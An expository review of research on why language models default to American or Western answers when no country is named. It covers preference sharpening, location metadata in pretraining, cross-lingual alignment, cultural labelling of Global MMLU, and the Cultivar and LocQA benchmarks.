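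How often users see "September" depends on how the software picks an answer. It appears in 60% of replies if the software draws at random according to the probabilities, and in 100% if the software always takes the most likely answer. A setting called temperature covers the range in between. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1.

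### How preference training could sharpen the majority

Preference training can change the probabilities themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people who rate answers favour familiar text, and that this is enough to narrow the range of a model's answers. They model the reward for an answer, leaving out a noise term that cancels later, as

r(a) = u(a) + α log P₀(a | q)

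Here u(a) is how useful the answer really is, P₀ is the reference model (the model before preference training), and α is how strongly raters prefer familiar text. The probability under P₀ stands in for familiarity because it reflects how common such text is.

Developers usually don't maximise the reward alone. They subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model, equal to β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The best possible result has a known form:

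P*(a | q) ∝ P₀(a | q) × exp(r(a) / β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the values still need rescaling to add up to 1. Putting the reward into this expression turns exp(α log P₀ / β) into P₀ raised to the power α/β, which gives

P*(a | q) ∝ P₀(a | q)^γ × exp(u(a) / β), where γ = 1 + α/β

If raters have any taste for the familiar, γ is above 1. If the answers are all equally useful, the factor with u(a) is the same for each and cancels out. That leaves the reference model's probabilities raised to a power. When α equals β, the power is 2:

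| Answer | After pretraining | Squared | Rescaled (γ = 2) | Always taking the likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 0.60 | 0.3600 | 0.81 | 1 |
| February | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 0.14 | 0 |
| April | 0.15 | 0.0225 | 0.05 | 0 |

The effect is the same as setting the temperature to 0.5, except that it is now part of the model.

The argument assumes that training reaches this optimum and that the answers are equally useful. The second assumption is more plausible for jokes than for school dates, because an American rater may mark "April" as wrong. If that makes the reward for "September" higher by β, the formula multiplies its weight by about 2.7, and its share rises from 60% to 80% even if raters have no preference for familiar answers. Rating guidelines could counteract this by telling raters to prefer a reply that asks where the user lives.

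Fairly good evidence suggests that raters prefer answers that are more probable under a base model. Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a collection of human ratings. Both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness score. The answer to which a base model gave a higher probability tended to get the higher rating for helpfulness. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65 with two base models, and each standard deviation of extra likelihood raised the odds of winning by 42% to 47%. In four other preference datasets, the preferred answer was the more likely one 4 to 12 percentage points more often than chance. However, that test did not hold correctness constant, and an AI model had supplied the ratings in one of the datasets.

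These estimates don't give the value of γ for any real assistant. Zhang and colleagues measured the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. Each developer also chooses its own β.

Zhang and colleagues measured the variety of poems from Tulu 3, an open model family with a saved copy from each training stage. On a scale where 100% means completely dissimilar poems, the base model scored 45.4%. The score fell to 20.8% after instruction tuning and to 10.8% after preference training. The argument about raters doesn't cover instruction tuning, which removed more than half of the variety before preference training roughly halved what was left.

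*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) gives another reason to look for causes other than raters. On prompts where every option should be equally likely, instruction-tuned models gave the same option in more than 94% of calls. On some prompts, the favoured option was more than a million times as probable as another, a gap of over 14 on the natural-log scale. Sharpening is an unlikely explanation for such a gap, because raising equal probabilities to any power γ leaves them equal. Even if the base model leaned slightly, say 26% to 24%, γ would have to be about 175.

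In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues attribute some of the lost variety to the fixed markers that show a model whose turn it is in a chat, and find that the loss persists even at high temperature. But instruction tuning does not always reduce variety. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that models can end up with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the dataset.

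In one test that did involve places, Zhang and colleagues asked models to name a US state, and the models kept answering with a few states such as California and Texas. When they asked for states with probabilities, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet gave a distribution close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, so the less common answers were still available after post-training. Tests that leave the country unstated and compare base models with instruction-tuned ones could show whether the same is true of countries.

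### Training with the source address

The formula suggests one remedy, which is to tell the model which country a page is about so that it doesn't have to guess. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) tested this in *MAPLE* by training models from scratch on a corpus of English-language online news that records each article's web address and country. In one version of the training data, each article began with extra lines giving its address, country and continent. The other version had the same articles without those lines. Everything else was the same, including the training length of 41.9 billion tokens.

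Mukherjee and colleagues trained ten models with 500 million parameters, 23 with 1 billion and two with 3 billion. They trained some on news from one continent and others on news from several, then tested models with and without location lines in the prompt. Comparing the four combinations of training data and prompt separates the effect of what a model learned in training from the effect of information in the prompt.

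LocalNewsQA, built for the test, has 18,700 multiple-choice questions about 17 countries. Of these, 17,000 name the country. The other 1,700 leave it out, and each comes with a second country where a different answer is right. One asks what news coverage would call two years of kindergarten. The answer is "JK-SK" in Canada and "Pre-K-K" in the United States, although the question mentions a province, which points to Canada. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 wrote the candidate questions, and software checked them against web sources. Three people then reviewed a sample of 100 and accepted 96 by majority vote.

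To pass a pair, a model must score the Canadian answer higher when the prompt says Canada and the American answer higher when it says the United States. A model that always prefers the same answer fails. The table shows the percentage of pairs that the models passed.

| Model size | Location in neither | In training only | In the prompt only | In both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0 | 0 | 6.04 | 7.78 |
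| 3 billion | 0 | 0 | 21.36 | 24.13 |

The zeros occur because the two prompts in a pair are identical without a location, so the model cannot switch its answer. A model can pass the pair test only when told the country, so the test measures capability rather than the default.

When the prompt included the location, training on location lines added 1.7 percentage points at 1 billion parameters and 2.8 at 3 billion. The gain grew with model size in percentage points, as Mukherjee and colleagues report, but relative to the comparison model it shrank from 29% to 13%. Going from 1 billion to 3 billion parameters helped far more than the location lines did, and even the best model failed three-quarters of the pairs. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

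The paper also reports larger accuracy gains, of 6.7 and 9.2 points, on the questions that leave out the country. Those figures compare models given the location at both stages with models given it at neither, so they include the benefit of telling the model the country. Ordinary models benefit from that too. When the prompt gave the location, the 3-billion-parameter base version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 passed 25.3% of the pairs, about as many as the best MAPLE model. The slightly larger Qwen 3.5 4B passed only 3.6%, so a larger model is not necessarily better at this.

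The test may underestimate how much models learned from the location lines. The prompts used invented web addresses with the country code at the end, while real addresses more often have it in the domain name. The prompts also named the country in plain English, which a model can use even if it has never seen a location line.

### Why the address carries most of the signal

Mukherjee and colleagues trained five more models with 1 billion parameters, each with a different selection of the location lines. They compared the models by perplexity, which is e raised to the average penalty per token, so a lower value means better prediction. The address alone gave nearly all the benefit of the full set. The country or continent alone gave less, and adding either to the address changed little.

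One reason is that many web addresses already indicate the country. Of 15.6 million addresses in the training data, 42.7% include a country code, and 35.4% have a national ending such as .ng for Nigeria. The names of news outlets probably supply much of the remaining information about the country. A simple classifier identified the country for 89.5% of test articles from a model's internal state just after the address. For a model trained without location lines, a classifier using the state after the headline identified it for 52.0%.

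But an address also identifies the newspaper, and knowing its house style and usual topics helps a model predict news text from any country. Because the comparison of location lines used perplexity, part of the address's advantage may have nothing to do with geography.

Location labels also could not replace missing text. When Mukherjee and colleagues left one continent out of training, perplexity on that continent's news rose with or without the labels. In the formula, a label helps with P(ℓ | q), but a model can learn P(a | q, ℓ) only from text about the place.

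The 3-billion-parameter model given the location at both stages did significantly better on three of six outside tests than the one given it at neither stage. The largest gain was 13.5 points on BLEnD, a test about everyday life in different countries. Keeping the address takes developers little extra work, since the crawl already contains it and preprocessing usually removes it. The evidence so far supports a small benefit from keeping it.

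### How the text states a fact

A page can say that the school year begins in September without saying where, or it can say that the school year begins in April in Japan. In *LECAT*, Mun, Sap and Elazar (2026) tested whether such differences in wording affect what a model learns. They invented two categories that no model could already know: "valins", who are poor, and "pezzdens", which are fast. They made several versions of TinyStories, a collection of simple synthetic stories, by inserting different text about these categories, and trained a 68-million-parameter model from scratch on each. One version only repeated the plain statement. Others gave individual examples, exceptions, or conditions that make the trait more or less likely. Two more combined all of these, one in random order and one from easy to hard.

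Mun and colleagues then checked whether the probability of the trait moved in the right direction as the context changed. After training on plain repetition, the basic association held in 90% of checks, meaning that the trait was at least as probable with the bare category name as with an irrelevant detail added. But contexts that should have strengthened the association raised the probability in only 3% of checks. After training on text with conditions, such contexts raised the probability in 62% of checks, but the basic association held in only 35%.

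The random mixture had the best overall pass rate, at 51%, against about 47% for plain repetition and around 40% for exceptions alone. Mun and colleagues conclude that varied wording leads to more flexible knowledge. But the advantage is small, and because each check compares two probabilities, random guessing would pass about half of them. The experiment also used only two invented categories.

The most relevant check for cultural defaults is whether a context that counts against the trait lowers its probability, as "in Japan" should lower the probability of "September". All the versions, including plain repetition, passed this check 86% to 97% of the time. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that repeating "school starts in September" would stop a model from adjusting when the user names a country.

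### Choosing fine-tuning text by its form

The style of the text could also matter in post-training. In *The Role of Dataset Linguistic Structure in the Cultural Awareness of Large Language Models*, Masoud, Feng and colleagues (2026) asked whether developers could use linguistic form to pick good examples for cultural fine-tuning. They measured properties such as vocabulary range, repetition and similarity of meaning in 9 to 13 datasets for each of Arabic, Japanese and Chinese. They then used principal component analysis, which combines overlapping measurements, to reduce these to three axes per language.

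For each axis, the researchers chose five datasets. From each dataset they took three sets of examples of equal size, one that ranked high on that axis, one that ranked low and one chosen at random. Each set usually had about 2,000 examples in Arabic and Japanese. They fine-tuned separate copies of three models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters, on each set. Since the sets matched in size and source, a consistent difference in scores on cultural tests should come from how the examples were worded and organised.

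In Japanese, high-ranking examples on the first axis, which mainly reflects meaning, beat random ones in 8 of 15 comparisons and lost in 1. Low-ranking examples won 2 and lost 3. In Arabic, the third axis gave the best results, but high-ranking examples won 9 comparisons and lost 2, while low-ranking ones won 8 and lost 3, so the results don't clearly favor either kind of text. Most of the other results were mixed or mostly ties, and with 18 ways of selecting examples, a few would look good by chance.

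The same text could also help one model and harm another. Examples from CIDAR, an Arabic instruction dataset, that ranked low on the third axis lowered a Llama model's average score and raised a DeepSeek model's by about the same amount. Masoud and colleagues conclude that no single linguistic rule works across languages and models. Their results support this conclusion better than they support any particular rule for choosing text.

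### Sharing knowledge across languages

The language of a question is also a clue to location, so P(ℓ | q) should put more weight on South Korea when the question is in Korean. *Cross-lingual alignment*, a common way of improving multilingual models, may weaken this clue. It makes a model's internal representations of the same content in different languages more alike, so that a fact learned from English text is also available in Korean. This helps with questions that have the same answer everywhere, such as the share of water in the human body, but it may do harm when someone asks in Korean for the emergency number and the model answers "911".

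*Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (Han, Agrawal and Briakou, 2025) measured both effects in Google's Gemma 3 12B, using Spanish, Indonesian, Korean, Greek, Chinese and Arabic. It tested knowledge that languages should share with Global MMLU, a translated exam, and local knowledge with BLEnD, after removing the country from each question. For example, removing "in Greece" from the end of a question left the Greek language as the clue to the country.

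The study compared the base model with versions aligned by four methods. The simplest was instruction tuning on about 6,000 English examples translated into each language. MidAlign added a step that makes the model's representations of a sentence and its translation more similar. CLO, a form of preference training, taught the model to prefer answers in the language of the question. English steering needed no further training. It took the average difference between the model's internal activity on English questions and on their translations, and added this difference to the model's activity as it ran.

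| Method | Global MMLU (%) | BLEnD without the country (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 58.9 | 47.6 |
| English steering | 59.1 | 47.0 |
| Translated instructions | 59.7 | 46.9 |
| CLO | 60.8 | 44.2 |

Global MMLU showed four improvements. MidAlign gained the most, reaching 61.2%, but it did worse than the base model on BLEnD, which a developer who looked only at Global MMLU would miss. About 40% of the BLEnD questions offered an answer associated with the United States or Britain, and the three trained models chose it more often as training went on.

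The experiment does not fully separate the effect of alignment from that of its training material. The three trained models learned from translated English examples, which may have taught them American or British content in Korean and Greek. English steering, which avoids that problem, caused a loss of only 0.6 points. The scoring also accepts only answers for Spain in Spanish and for Algeria in Arabic, so it marks a good Mexican or Egyptian answer wrong.

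Han and colleagues then tested whether the model still contained the local knowledge. They compared its internal activity on questions that did and didn't name the country, and added the average difference to a late layer. In the base model, this raised BLEnD accuracy from 47.6% to 55.3%, and from 52.2% to 64.9% in Korean, without lowering the Global MMLU score. The model evidently contained more local knowledge than it used by default. But part of the gain may come from the test format, because they derived the adjustment from 100 BLEnD questions.

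The same kind of steering recovered less in the models trained with CLO and MidAlign. Han and colleagues infer that alignment permanently erases some cultural knowledge. This result doesn't establish that, because a model may still contain a fact that one steering method fails to bring out. A more direct check would be to ask the aligned models the original questions with the country named.

### From small models to large ones

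Training a frontier model even once is very expensive, so experiments that train many versions from scratch use small models. Researchers can change one thing, hold the rest constant and see whether behaviour changes. If it does, that is good evidence that the change has an effect at that size, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect will be in a frontier model.

Several of these effects varied with model size. The relative benefit of location lines in MAPLE fell by more than half between 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, and Mukherjee and colleagues tested nothing larger. Mun and colleagues also examined existing open models, using 199 pairs of categories and traits that included national stereotypes. A strengthening context raised the probability of the trait in 82% of cases in the smallest model, which had 14 million parameters, but in close to 50% of cases in the largest,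 which had 12 billion and 32 billion. In one model family, flexible use was unrelated to how closely the training text linked a category and a trait in models of up to 410 million parameters, but there was a weak positive relation in models of 1 billion or more.

Chance differences between training runs can also affect results. In *Different Corpora, Different Skills?*, Vaira, Chavales and Nugues (2026) trained matching small models on the 1911 *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and on a mixture that included children's language and dialogue. They ran each experiment with two random seeds, the numbers that set a model's starting state and the order of its data. Models trained on the mixture had better grammar scores in all 20 comparisons. Those trained on the encyclopedia did better on a test of keeping track of objects in 18 of 20, but the size of their lead was unstable. For one type of model,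 it was 22.6 points with one seed and 5.5 with the other. A difference of two or three points from a single run, as in MAPLE, therefore needs to be checked with more runs.

The most direct test of the mixture formula would be to train models on different shares of American text, keeping the total amount of text constant, and ask them questions that don't name a country. If the formula is right, the probability a base model gives the American answer should rise and fall with that share. Repeating the measurement after instruction tuning and again after preference training would show how much each stage adds. Mukherjee and colleagues came closest to this test when they left whole continents out of the training data, but they measured how well the models predicted news text, not which country's answers the models gave. A university could run this experiment, since each of their 1-billion-parameter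 models took about five days to train on four graphics processors.

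## What the MMLU benchmark measures when its cultural content is labelled

Han and colleagues used a translated exam, Global MMLU, to measure knowledge that should be the same in every language. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the original exam, MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), in English in 2020. It has 14,042 multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law, and a lot of the material is American. One accounting question is about when a certain kind of warranty arises under the Uniform Commercial Code, a set of trade rules used in American states. A model that answers it correctly in Korean can evidently read Korean and has learned some American law, but it may have learned no Korean law.

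Developers quote MMLU scores as signs of general competence, so it matters how much of the exam is culturally specific. In *Global MMLU*, Singh, Romanou and colleagues (2024) had people mark which questions in a sample depend on a particular culture or place.

### One exam, many translations

Translating MMLU is a cheap way to get a test in another language, and several groups have done it. Barth and Rehm (2025), in *Multilingual European Language Models*, compare the main versions:

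| Version | Languages | Translator |
|---|---|---|
| Okapi (2023) | 26 | ChatGPT |
| EU20 (2024) | 20 | DeepL |
| MMMLU (OpenAI, 2024) | 14 | professional translators |
| Global MMLU (2024) | 42, including English | Google Translate, professionals and volunteers |

A translated benchmark gives every language the same questions, so scores in Polish and Greek should be comparable, provided the translations are accurate. Barth and Rehm point out that one badly translated option can change the whole problem in a multiple-choice question. A manual check of suspicious translations in EU20 found error rates of up to 2.3%, depending on the language.

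The amount of human work also varies greatly across the 42 languages. Singh and colleagues first ran the whole exam through Google Translate. Paid professionals then corrected the Arabic, French, Hindi and Spanish versions, and ten more languages came from MMMLU. In another 11, volunteers corrected only part of the exam, at least 50 questions per language. The remaining 16 are entirely machine-translated.

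### How 200 people labelled the questions

Singh and colleagues drew 50 random questions from each of the 57 subjects, 2,850 in total, or about a fifth of the exam. They gave these to 200 annotators, some paid and some volunteers. For each English question, the annotators decided whether a correct answer required knowledge of a culture (its customs, beliefs or art), of a region, or of a dialect of English. If so, they picked the culture or region from a list.

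At least three people reviewed each question, and some questions had ten. A tag counted if half or more of the reviewers chose it. Questions with at least one such tag were labelled culturally sensitive, and the others were labelled culturally agnostic.

By this rule 792 questions, or 28%, were sensitive. Just over half of those needed only regional knowledge and about a third only cultural knowledge. Most of the rest needed both, and few needed knowledge of dialect. Among questions with a single culture tag, 86.5% were Western and 4%, the next largest share, were South Asian. Among those with a single region tag, 64.5% were about North America and 20.4% about Europe. Almost three-quarters of the questions on Western culture required knowledge of the United States.

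Singh and colleagues overstate their result when they write at one point that 28% of the questions require knowledge of Western cultures, because the 28% includes questions about every culture and region. Their percentages put questions that require knowledge of North America at roughly 12% of the sample, and of Europe at about 4%.

The sensitive questions cluster in a few kinds of subject. The last column of the table gives each group's size in the full exam, which the sample does not reflect.

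| Subject group | Labelled | Sensitive | Share sensitive | Questions in the full exam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 650 | 442 | 68% | 4,705 |
| Social sciences | 600 | 208 | 35% | 3,077 |
| Science, technology and mathematics | 950 | 23 | 2% | 3,153 |
| Medicine | 350 | 19 | 5% | 1,505 |
| Business | 200 | 36 | 18% | 719 |
| Other | 100 | 64 | 64% | 883 |

(The text of the study gives 30 sensitive questions in science, technology and mathematics, or about 3%, where its table has 23.)

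The sample gives every subject the same weight, but in the full exam professional law has 1,534 questions while many subjects have about 100. Multiplying each group's share of sensitive questions by its full size gives about 5,100 sensitive questions, or 36% of the exam. This estimate is rough because it assumes that a large subject such as professional law resembles the average of its group. Still, 28% is probably too low for the full set of 14,042 questions, which reported MMLU scores usually cover.

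The labels are less certain in some subjects than in others. Singh and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement among annotators and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 when everyone agrees and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. Annotators were unanimous on anatomy. Six subjects had notable disagreement, including high school US history, which is surprising because the subject is clearly about one country. The formula may partly explain this. If 95% of the votes in a subject are "sensitive" and the few dissenting votes fall at random, alpha is close to zero even though nearly everyone agrees.

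Moral Scenarios had the most disagreement. It asks whether people in short stories behaved wrongly, and its instructions specify moral standards in the US. All 50 sampled questions were ultimately labelled sensitive. The full exam has 895 Moral Scenarios questions, enough to affect the total considerably. Counting them as agnostic would lower the estimated share of sensitive questions in the exam to about 31%.

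The annotators may also have labelled some culturally specific questions as agnostic. They classed every sampled question in Clinical Knowledge that way, although treatment guidelines, drug names and units differ between countries. People tend not to notice that something is local when they are used to it, and majority voting doesn't correct for that if most of the voters are used to the same things.

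### Two models with the same score

Let w be the share of sensitive questions in a test. A model's total score is then

total = w × (score on sensitive questions) + (1 − w) × (score on agnostic questions)

Many different pairs of scores give the same total. Here are two invented models that tie when 28% of the questions are sensitive, with their totals for two other mixtures:

| | Sensitive | Agnostic | Total, w = 28% | Total, w = 36% | Total, w = 50% |
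|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 80 | 82.8 | 83.6 | 85.0 |
| Model B | 72 | 87 | 82.8 | 81.6 | 79.5 |

The overall score of 82.8 for both models doesn't show that Model B gets 28% of the sensitive questions wrong and Model A only 10%. The tie also depends on the share of sensitive questions. If that share were 36%, as estimated for the full exam, Model A would lead by two points without either model changing.

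Most of the sensitive questions are about the United States and Europe, so Model A may simply know more about those places and may not be the better choice for users around the world. African culture accounts for 1.1% of the culture tags, or about four questions in the entire sample. A model could get all of them wrong and still score above 99% on the sensitive questions. Splitting the score is an improvement on a single total, but the score on the sensitive questions mostly measures Western knowledge.

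### What the rank changes mean

Singh and colleagues tested 14 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all of which newer models have overtaken. In each language, they ranked the models on the whole labelled sample and then on each subset. An average of 3.4 models changed rank on the agnostic questions, by a total of 3.7 places, compared with 5.7 models and 7.3 places on the sensitive questions. In Chinese, an extreme case, four models changed rank on the agnostic questions and 12 of the 14 did on the sensitive ones.

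The study takes this as evidence that cultural content distorts rankings. Some of the difference, though, is arithmetic. Agnostic questions make up 72% of the sample, so the ranking on the whole sample is mostly a ranking on agnostic questions to begin with. It follows from the formula for the total that

sensitive − total = 0.72 × (sensitive − agnostic)

total − agnostic = 0.28 × (sensitive − agnostic)

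Every model's sensitive score is therefore 2.6 times as far from its total as its agnostic score. This would be true even if the labels had been assigned at random in the same proportions. The smaller subset is also noisier. For a model that gets 60% right, the standard error is about 1.7 points on the 792 sensitive questions and 1.1 points on the 2,058 agnostic ones. A good check would be to draw 792 questions at random many times and count how many models change rank on average. Only changes beyond that number need a cultural explanation.

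Subject matter is a further complication. Humanities questions make up 56% of the sensitive subset but 10% of the agnostic one. Science, technology and mathematics make up 3% and 45%. A model that is good at history and weak at algebra will rise on the sensitive questions whatever it knows about other cultures. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, for example, fell three places on the sensitive questions in German and Spanish and rose one place on the agnostic ones. It may lack Western cultural knowledge, or it may just be better at mathematics than at the humanities. The Aya Expanse and Command R models tended to rise on the sensitive questions. (Their developer, Cohere, also led the study.)

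In the labelled sample, models did better on the sensitive questions. Large models averaged 66.8% on these and 61.6% on the agnostic ones, and small and mid-size models had the same pattern. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the subject mix, since models do better in the humanities and social sciences than in science and medicine.

Global MMLU also has a smaller version, Global MMLU Lite, with 200 culturally sensitive and 200 culturally agnostic questions in each of 15 languages. To balance the subjects, it leaves out the 14 in which every question had the same label and, where possible, includes equal numbers of each kind from the rest. On this version, models did worse on the sensitive questions than on the agnostic ones. Their apparent advantage on sensitive questions in the full set had come from differences in subject, such as between history and algebra.

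Lite is the fairer comparison. Singh and colleagues report that performance on it still varied more on the sensitive questions, particularly in languages with little digital text. But with 200 questions per half, the standard error of a score is over three points, so models with similar scores can change rank by chance. The rankings are less convincing evidence than the finding that sensitive questions are harder within the same subject.

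### Human and machine translation

The sensitive questions also allowed a comparison of human and machine translation in three languages, each with a different level of digital resources. In French, models generally did better on the human translation. In Korean, the gap narrowed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen 2.5 32B, but not for two Cohere models trained on a lot of Korean text. In Yoruba, which is spoken in Nigeria and neighbouring countries, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did significantly better on the machine translation.

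Singh and colleagues suggest that models learn much of their Yoruba from machine-translated text, so a machine-translated test resembles their training data. If so, such tests make models look best in the languages that have the fewest other tests. A simpler explanation is that a literal translation may keep English terms and word order, which would help a model that is strongest in English. Either way, the machine-translated score overstates how well the model handles Yoruba as people write it, although one language is limited evidence about all languages with little text.

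### In defence of a shared exam

Barth and Rehm argue that questions about American history or religion are not meaningful for judging how well a model reasons and answers questions in European languages and cultures. One defence of these questions is that American law and history are subjects like any other, and people in Seoul and Lagos study them. The reasons Americans wrote a new constitution in 1787 are also the same in Yoruba as in English, so a model that gets such a question right in English and wrong in Yoruba probably has a problem with Yoruba. Exams from different countries can't show this, because a lower score on a Nigerian exam might only mean that the exam was harder.

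A mostly American exam might still rank models sensibly for other countries. In their own test of regional knowledge, Romanou and colleagues found that models' ranking within a language mostly matched their overall ranking.

This defence works for individual questions and for comparisons between languages, but it doesn't justify treating a high score in Yoruba as proof that a model knows what Yoruba speakers need to know. That is a question of construct validity, or whether a test measures what people say it measures. Someone testing knowledge of the world's legal systems, for example, would be unlikely to take most of the questions from one country.

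The labels also don't show which country a model assumes, because a question can count as culturally sensitive and still name its country. If a law question doesn't name a country and the answer key follows American law, a model gains a mark by assuming the country is the United States.

### When the exam helps choose the training text

Singh and colleagues warn that developers who optimise for translated MMLU may build its cultural biases into their models. This could happen, for example, when developers choose pretraining text. FineWeb-Edu used a language model to rate web pages for educational value, trained a classifier on the ratings, and compared cutoffs for the classifier's scores by training small models and testing them on benchmarks that included MMLU. DCLM, also from 2024, gave researchers a common pool of web text and compared their filters by the resulting models' scores on benchmarks,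 including MMLU. Some later methods rank pages directly by their similarity to benchmark questions.

Suppose a developer is choosing between two filters. One keeps more pages on American history and government, which raises the score on sensitive questions by four points and doesn't change the score on agnostic questions. The other raises the agnostic score by one point and doesn't change the sensitive score. Because 28% of the questions are sensitive, the total rises by 1.1 points with the first filter and 0.7 with the second, so the developer picks the first. A third filter that kept more pages about schools in Ghana would barely raise the total, because almost none of the exam's questions are about Ghana, and the developer would drop it.

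Choosing data filters by MMLU score can favour American text even if no one prefers it. The next model then scores higher on MMLU, so the developer has no reason to doubt the choice. It is harder to say how strong this effect is in practice. A filter for textbook-like pages also improves performance in mathematics and science, and most MMLU questions are still labelled culturally agnostic, so much of what such filters select may be culturally neutral. A developer could test this by choosing filters on the agnostic questions alone and seeing whether the choice changes.

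### What a developer reports

Singh and colleagues recommended in 2024 that developers report the two parts of the exam separately. This takes no extra computation, since the labels are public and cover a fifth of the exam. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, gives a single figure for Global MMLU, an average accuracy of 94.0% over 42 languages. The company's earlier Fable 5 scored 93.6% and its Opus 5 scored 92.5%.

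If the culturally sensitive questions make up 36% of the exam, a model that scores 94.0% overall gets between 83% and 100% of them right, depending on how many of its errors fall on those questions. An average over languages conceals even more, since a score 40 points lower in a single language would reduce a 42-language average by less than one point.

Scores this high also make models hard to tell apart. Fable 5.1 leads Fable 5 by 0.4 points in a single run, and some of the remaining errors may be in the translations or the answer key.

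Alongside Global MMLU, Anthropic reports results on MILU, which covers ten Indian languages and English and includes questions about Indian culture. Fable 5.1 scored 93.0%, again reported as a single average. OpenAI, which commissioned the MMMLU translations, has also built IndQA, a separate test of knowledge about India. A regional test gives more information about culture than splitting an exam with so few questions about most of the world, but only for the region it covers.

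### Changing only the country

Labelling sorts existing questions, so the two groups will usually differ in more than culture. *Cultivar* (Chen, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by setting the same sentence in another country. It covers translation into English and starts from FLORES, a standard test whose sentences were written in English and then translated into many other languages. As a result, a test of translation from Japanese often has little to do with Japan.

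The dataset was built from 200 FLORES sentences, each containing at least two names, such as those of people, places or organisations. GPT-5.5 rewrote each sentence for each locale, keeping its structure but replacing the names and other local details. One bilingual annotator per locale, who had lived there, checked the rewrites. The annotators accepted 70% of them unchanged, edited about 28% and restored the original sentence in the rest. The finished set covers 27 locales, some of which share a language. Chinese, for example, has versions set in China, Singapore, Britain and the United States.

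Chen and colleagues had 32 open models translate the original and the rewritten sentences. They scored the translations with BLEU and chrF. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how many short runs of tokens a translation shares with a reference translation, and chrF does much the same with characters. The main measure is the score on the rewritten sentences minus the score on the originals.

For most models, BLEU scores on the two sets differed by no more than two points. The ranking barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.93 in every locale. Two models did much worse on the new sentences. Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B lost 8.9 points, and Seed-X-PPO-7B, a model specialised for translation, lost 9.7. These two models had the highest scores on the original FLORES, ahead of much larger models.

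A likely reason is that their training had fitted them to FLORES or to very similar text. Chen and colleagues looked for direct signs of memorisation by counting words from the original reference that appeared in translations of the rewritten sentences. Such words were rare for all models, at around 1%, although Seed-X had the highest rate. The two models therefore seem to have adapted to the style of the test without memorising it. Both were still among the best on the new sentences despite the drop.

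The versions in the same language give the most direct evidence about countries. The table shows the average change over all 32 models:

| Language and setting | Change in BLEU | Change in chrF |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi, United States | +1.38 | +1.36 |
| Hindi, India | +1.00 | −0.76 |
| Hindi, Germany | −0.28 | −1.31 |
| Chinese, United States | +0.92 | +1.11 |
| Chinese, Britain | −1.03 | −0.52 |
| Chinese, China | −1.51 | −1.06 |
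| Chinese, Singapore | −4.29 | −2.22 |

In both languages the models did best on sentences set in the United States, which Chen and colleagues attribute to training data that centres on the US. But the gap between the American and Indian versions in Hindi is small by BLEU, and other locales fit the pattern less well. Malagasy sentences set in Madagascar gained 2.53 BLEU points and Yoruba sentences set in Nigeria gained 1.48, more than either American version, though the American versions gained most by chrF. GPT-5.5 and a single editor produced each version, and each has its own English reference, so some versions may just be easier to translate.

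A native Chinese speaker counted the errors in translations by ten of the models and found 277 for the version set in China, 279 for Britain and 199 for the United States. The nearly equal totals for China and Britain suggest that the advantage is specific to the United States rather than shared by English-speaking countries.

But China and Britain had different kinds of errors. For China, 54 were mistakes in Pinyin, the standard way of writing Chinese names in Latin letters. These mistakes don't occur with American names, which were English to begin with, and they account for about two-thirds of the difference between China and the United States. As with the Arabic place names that Naous and Xu studied, part of the apparent preference for Western content is a difficulty with the language. The British version had no Pinyin errors. Its translations had more mistakes in names than the American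 ones, and 22 errors in numbers and units compared with five. Some of these involved pounds as money or weight.

The smaller models accounted for the lower error count on the American version. The three largest, all Qwen 3.5 models with 27 to 122 billion parameters, made a total of 27 errors on the version set in China and 31 on each of the other two.

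## Questions that leave the country unstated

Every sentence in Cultivar indicates its setting through names and places, so the models that translated the sentences never had to assume a country. To find a model's cultural default, researchers leave the country out of the question, let the model answer freely, and note which countries the answer fits. The score measures which country the model chose, not how accurate its answer was.

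Two large tests from 2026 use questions that leave the country unstated, and they show biases towards different countries. LocQA asks about practical facts, and models' answers lean towards the United States. CROQ asks about culture in general, and the answers favour Japan most, excluding those about countries where the question's language is spoken.

### How LocQA counts American answers

LocQA, a test by Mor-Lan and colleagues, has 44 questions, mostly about local facts such as the emergency number, the currency and the date when middle schoolers go back to school. Bilingual annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and collected the correct answers for 49 locales, for a total of 2,156 answers. Japanese has one locale and Spanish has 20, including the United States. The translators avoided words that would point to a country. In Hebrew, for example, they used a general word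 for "parliament" because "Knesset" would mean Israel's.

Each of the 32 models received only the question. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged the responses using a list of the local answers and the American one. It marked which of these answers each response presented as correct. People checked 80 of its judgments and agreed with 92% of them.

The measure of global bias is

B_US = P_obs − P_exp

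P_obs is the share of questions on which the response includes the American answer. P_exp corrects for coincidence. In the LocQA data, for example, Indonesia's drinking age is 21, as in the United States, so answering "21" in Indonesian is not evidence of a bias toward American answers. P_exp is the average, across questions, of the fraction of the language's locales where the American answer is also right. A model that picked one locale at random for each question would score about zero. The overall figure averages the 11 languages other than English.

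A separate measure compares locales that share a language:

B_R(c) = P_obs(c) / P_exp(c)

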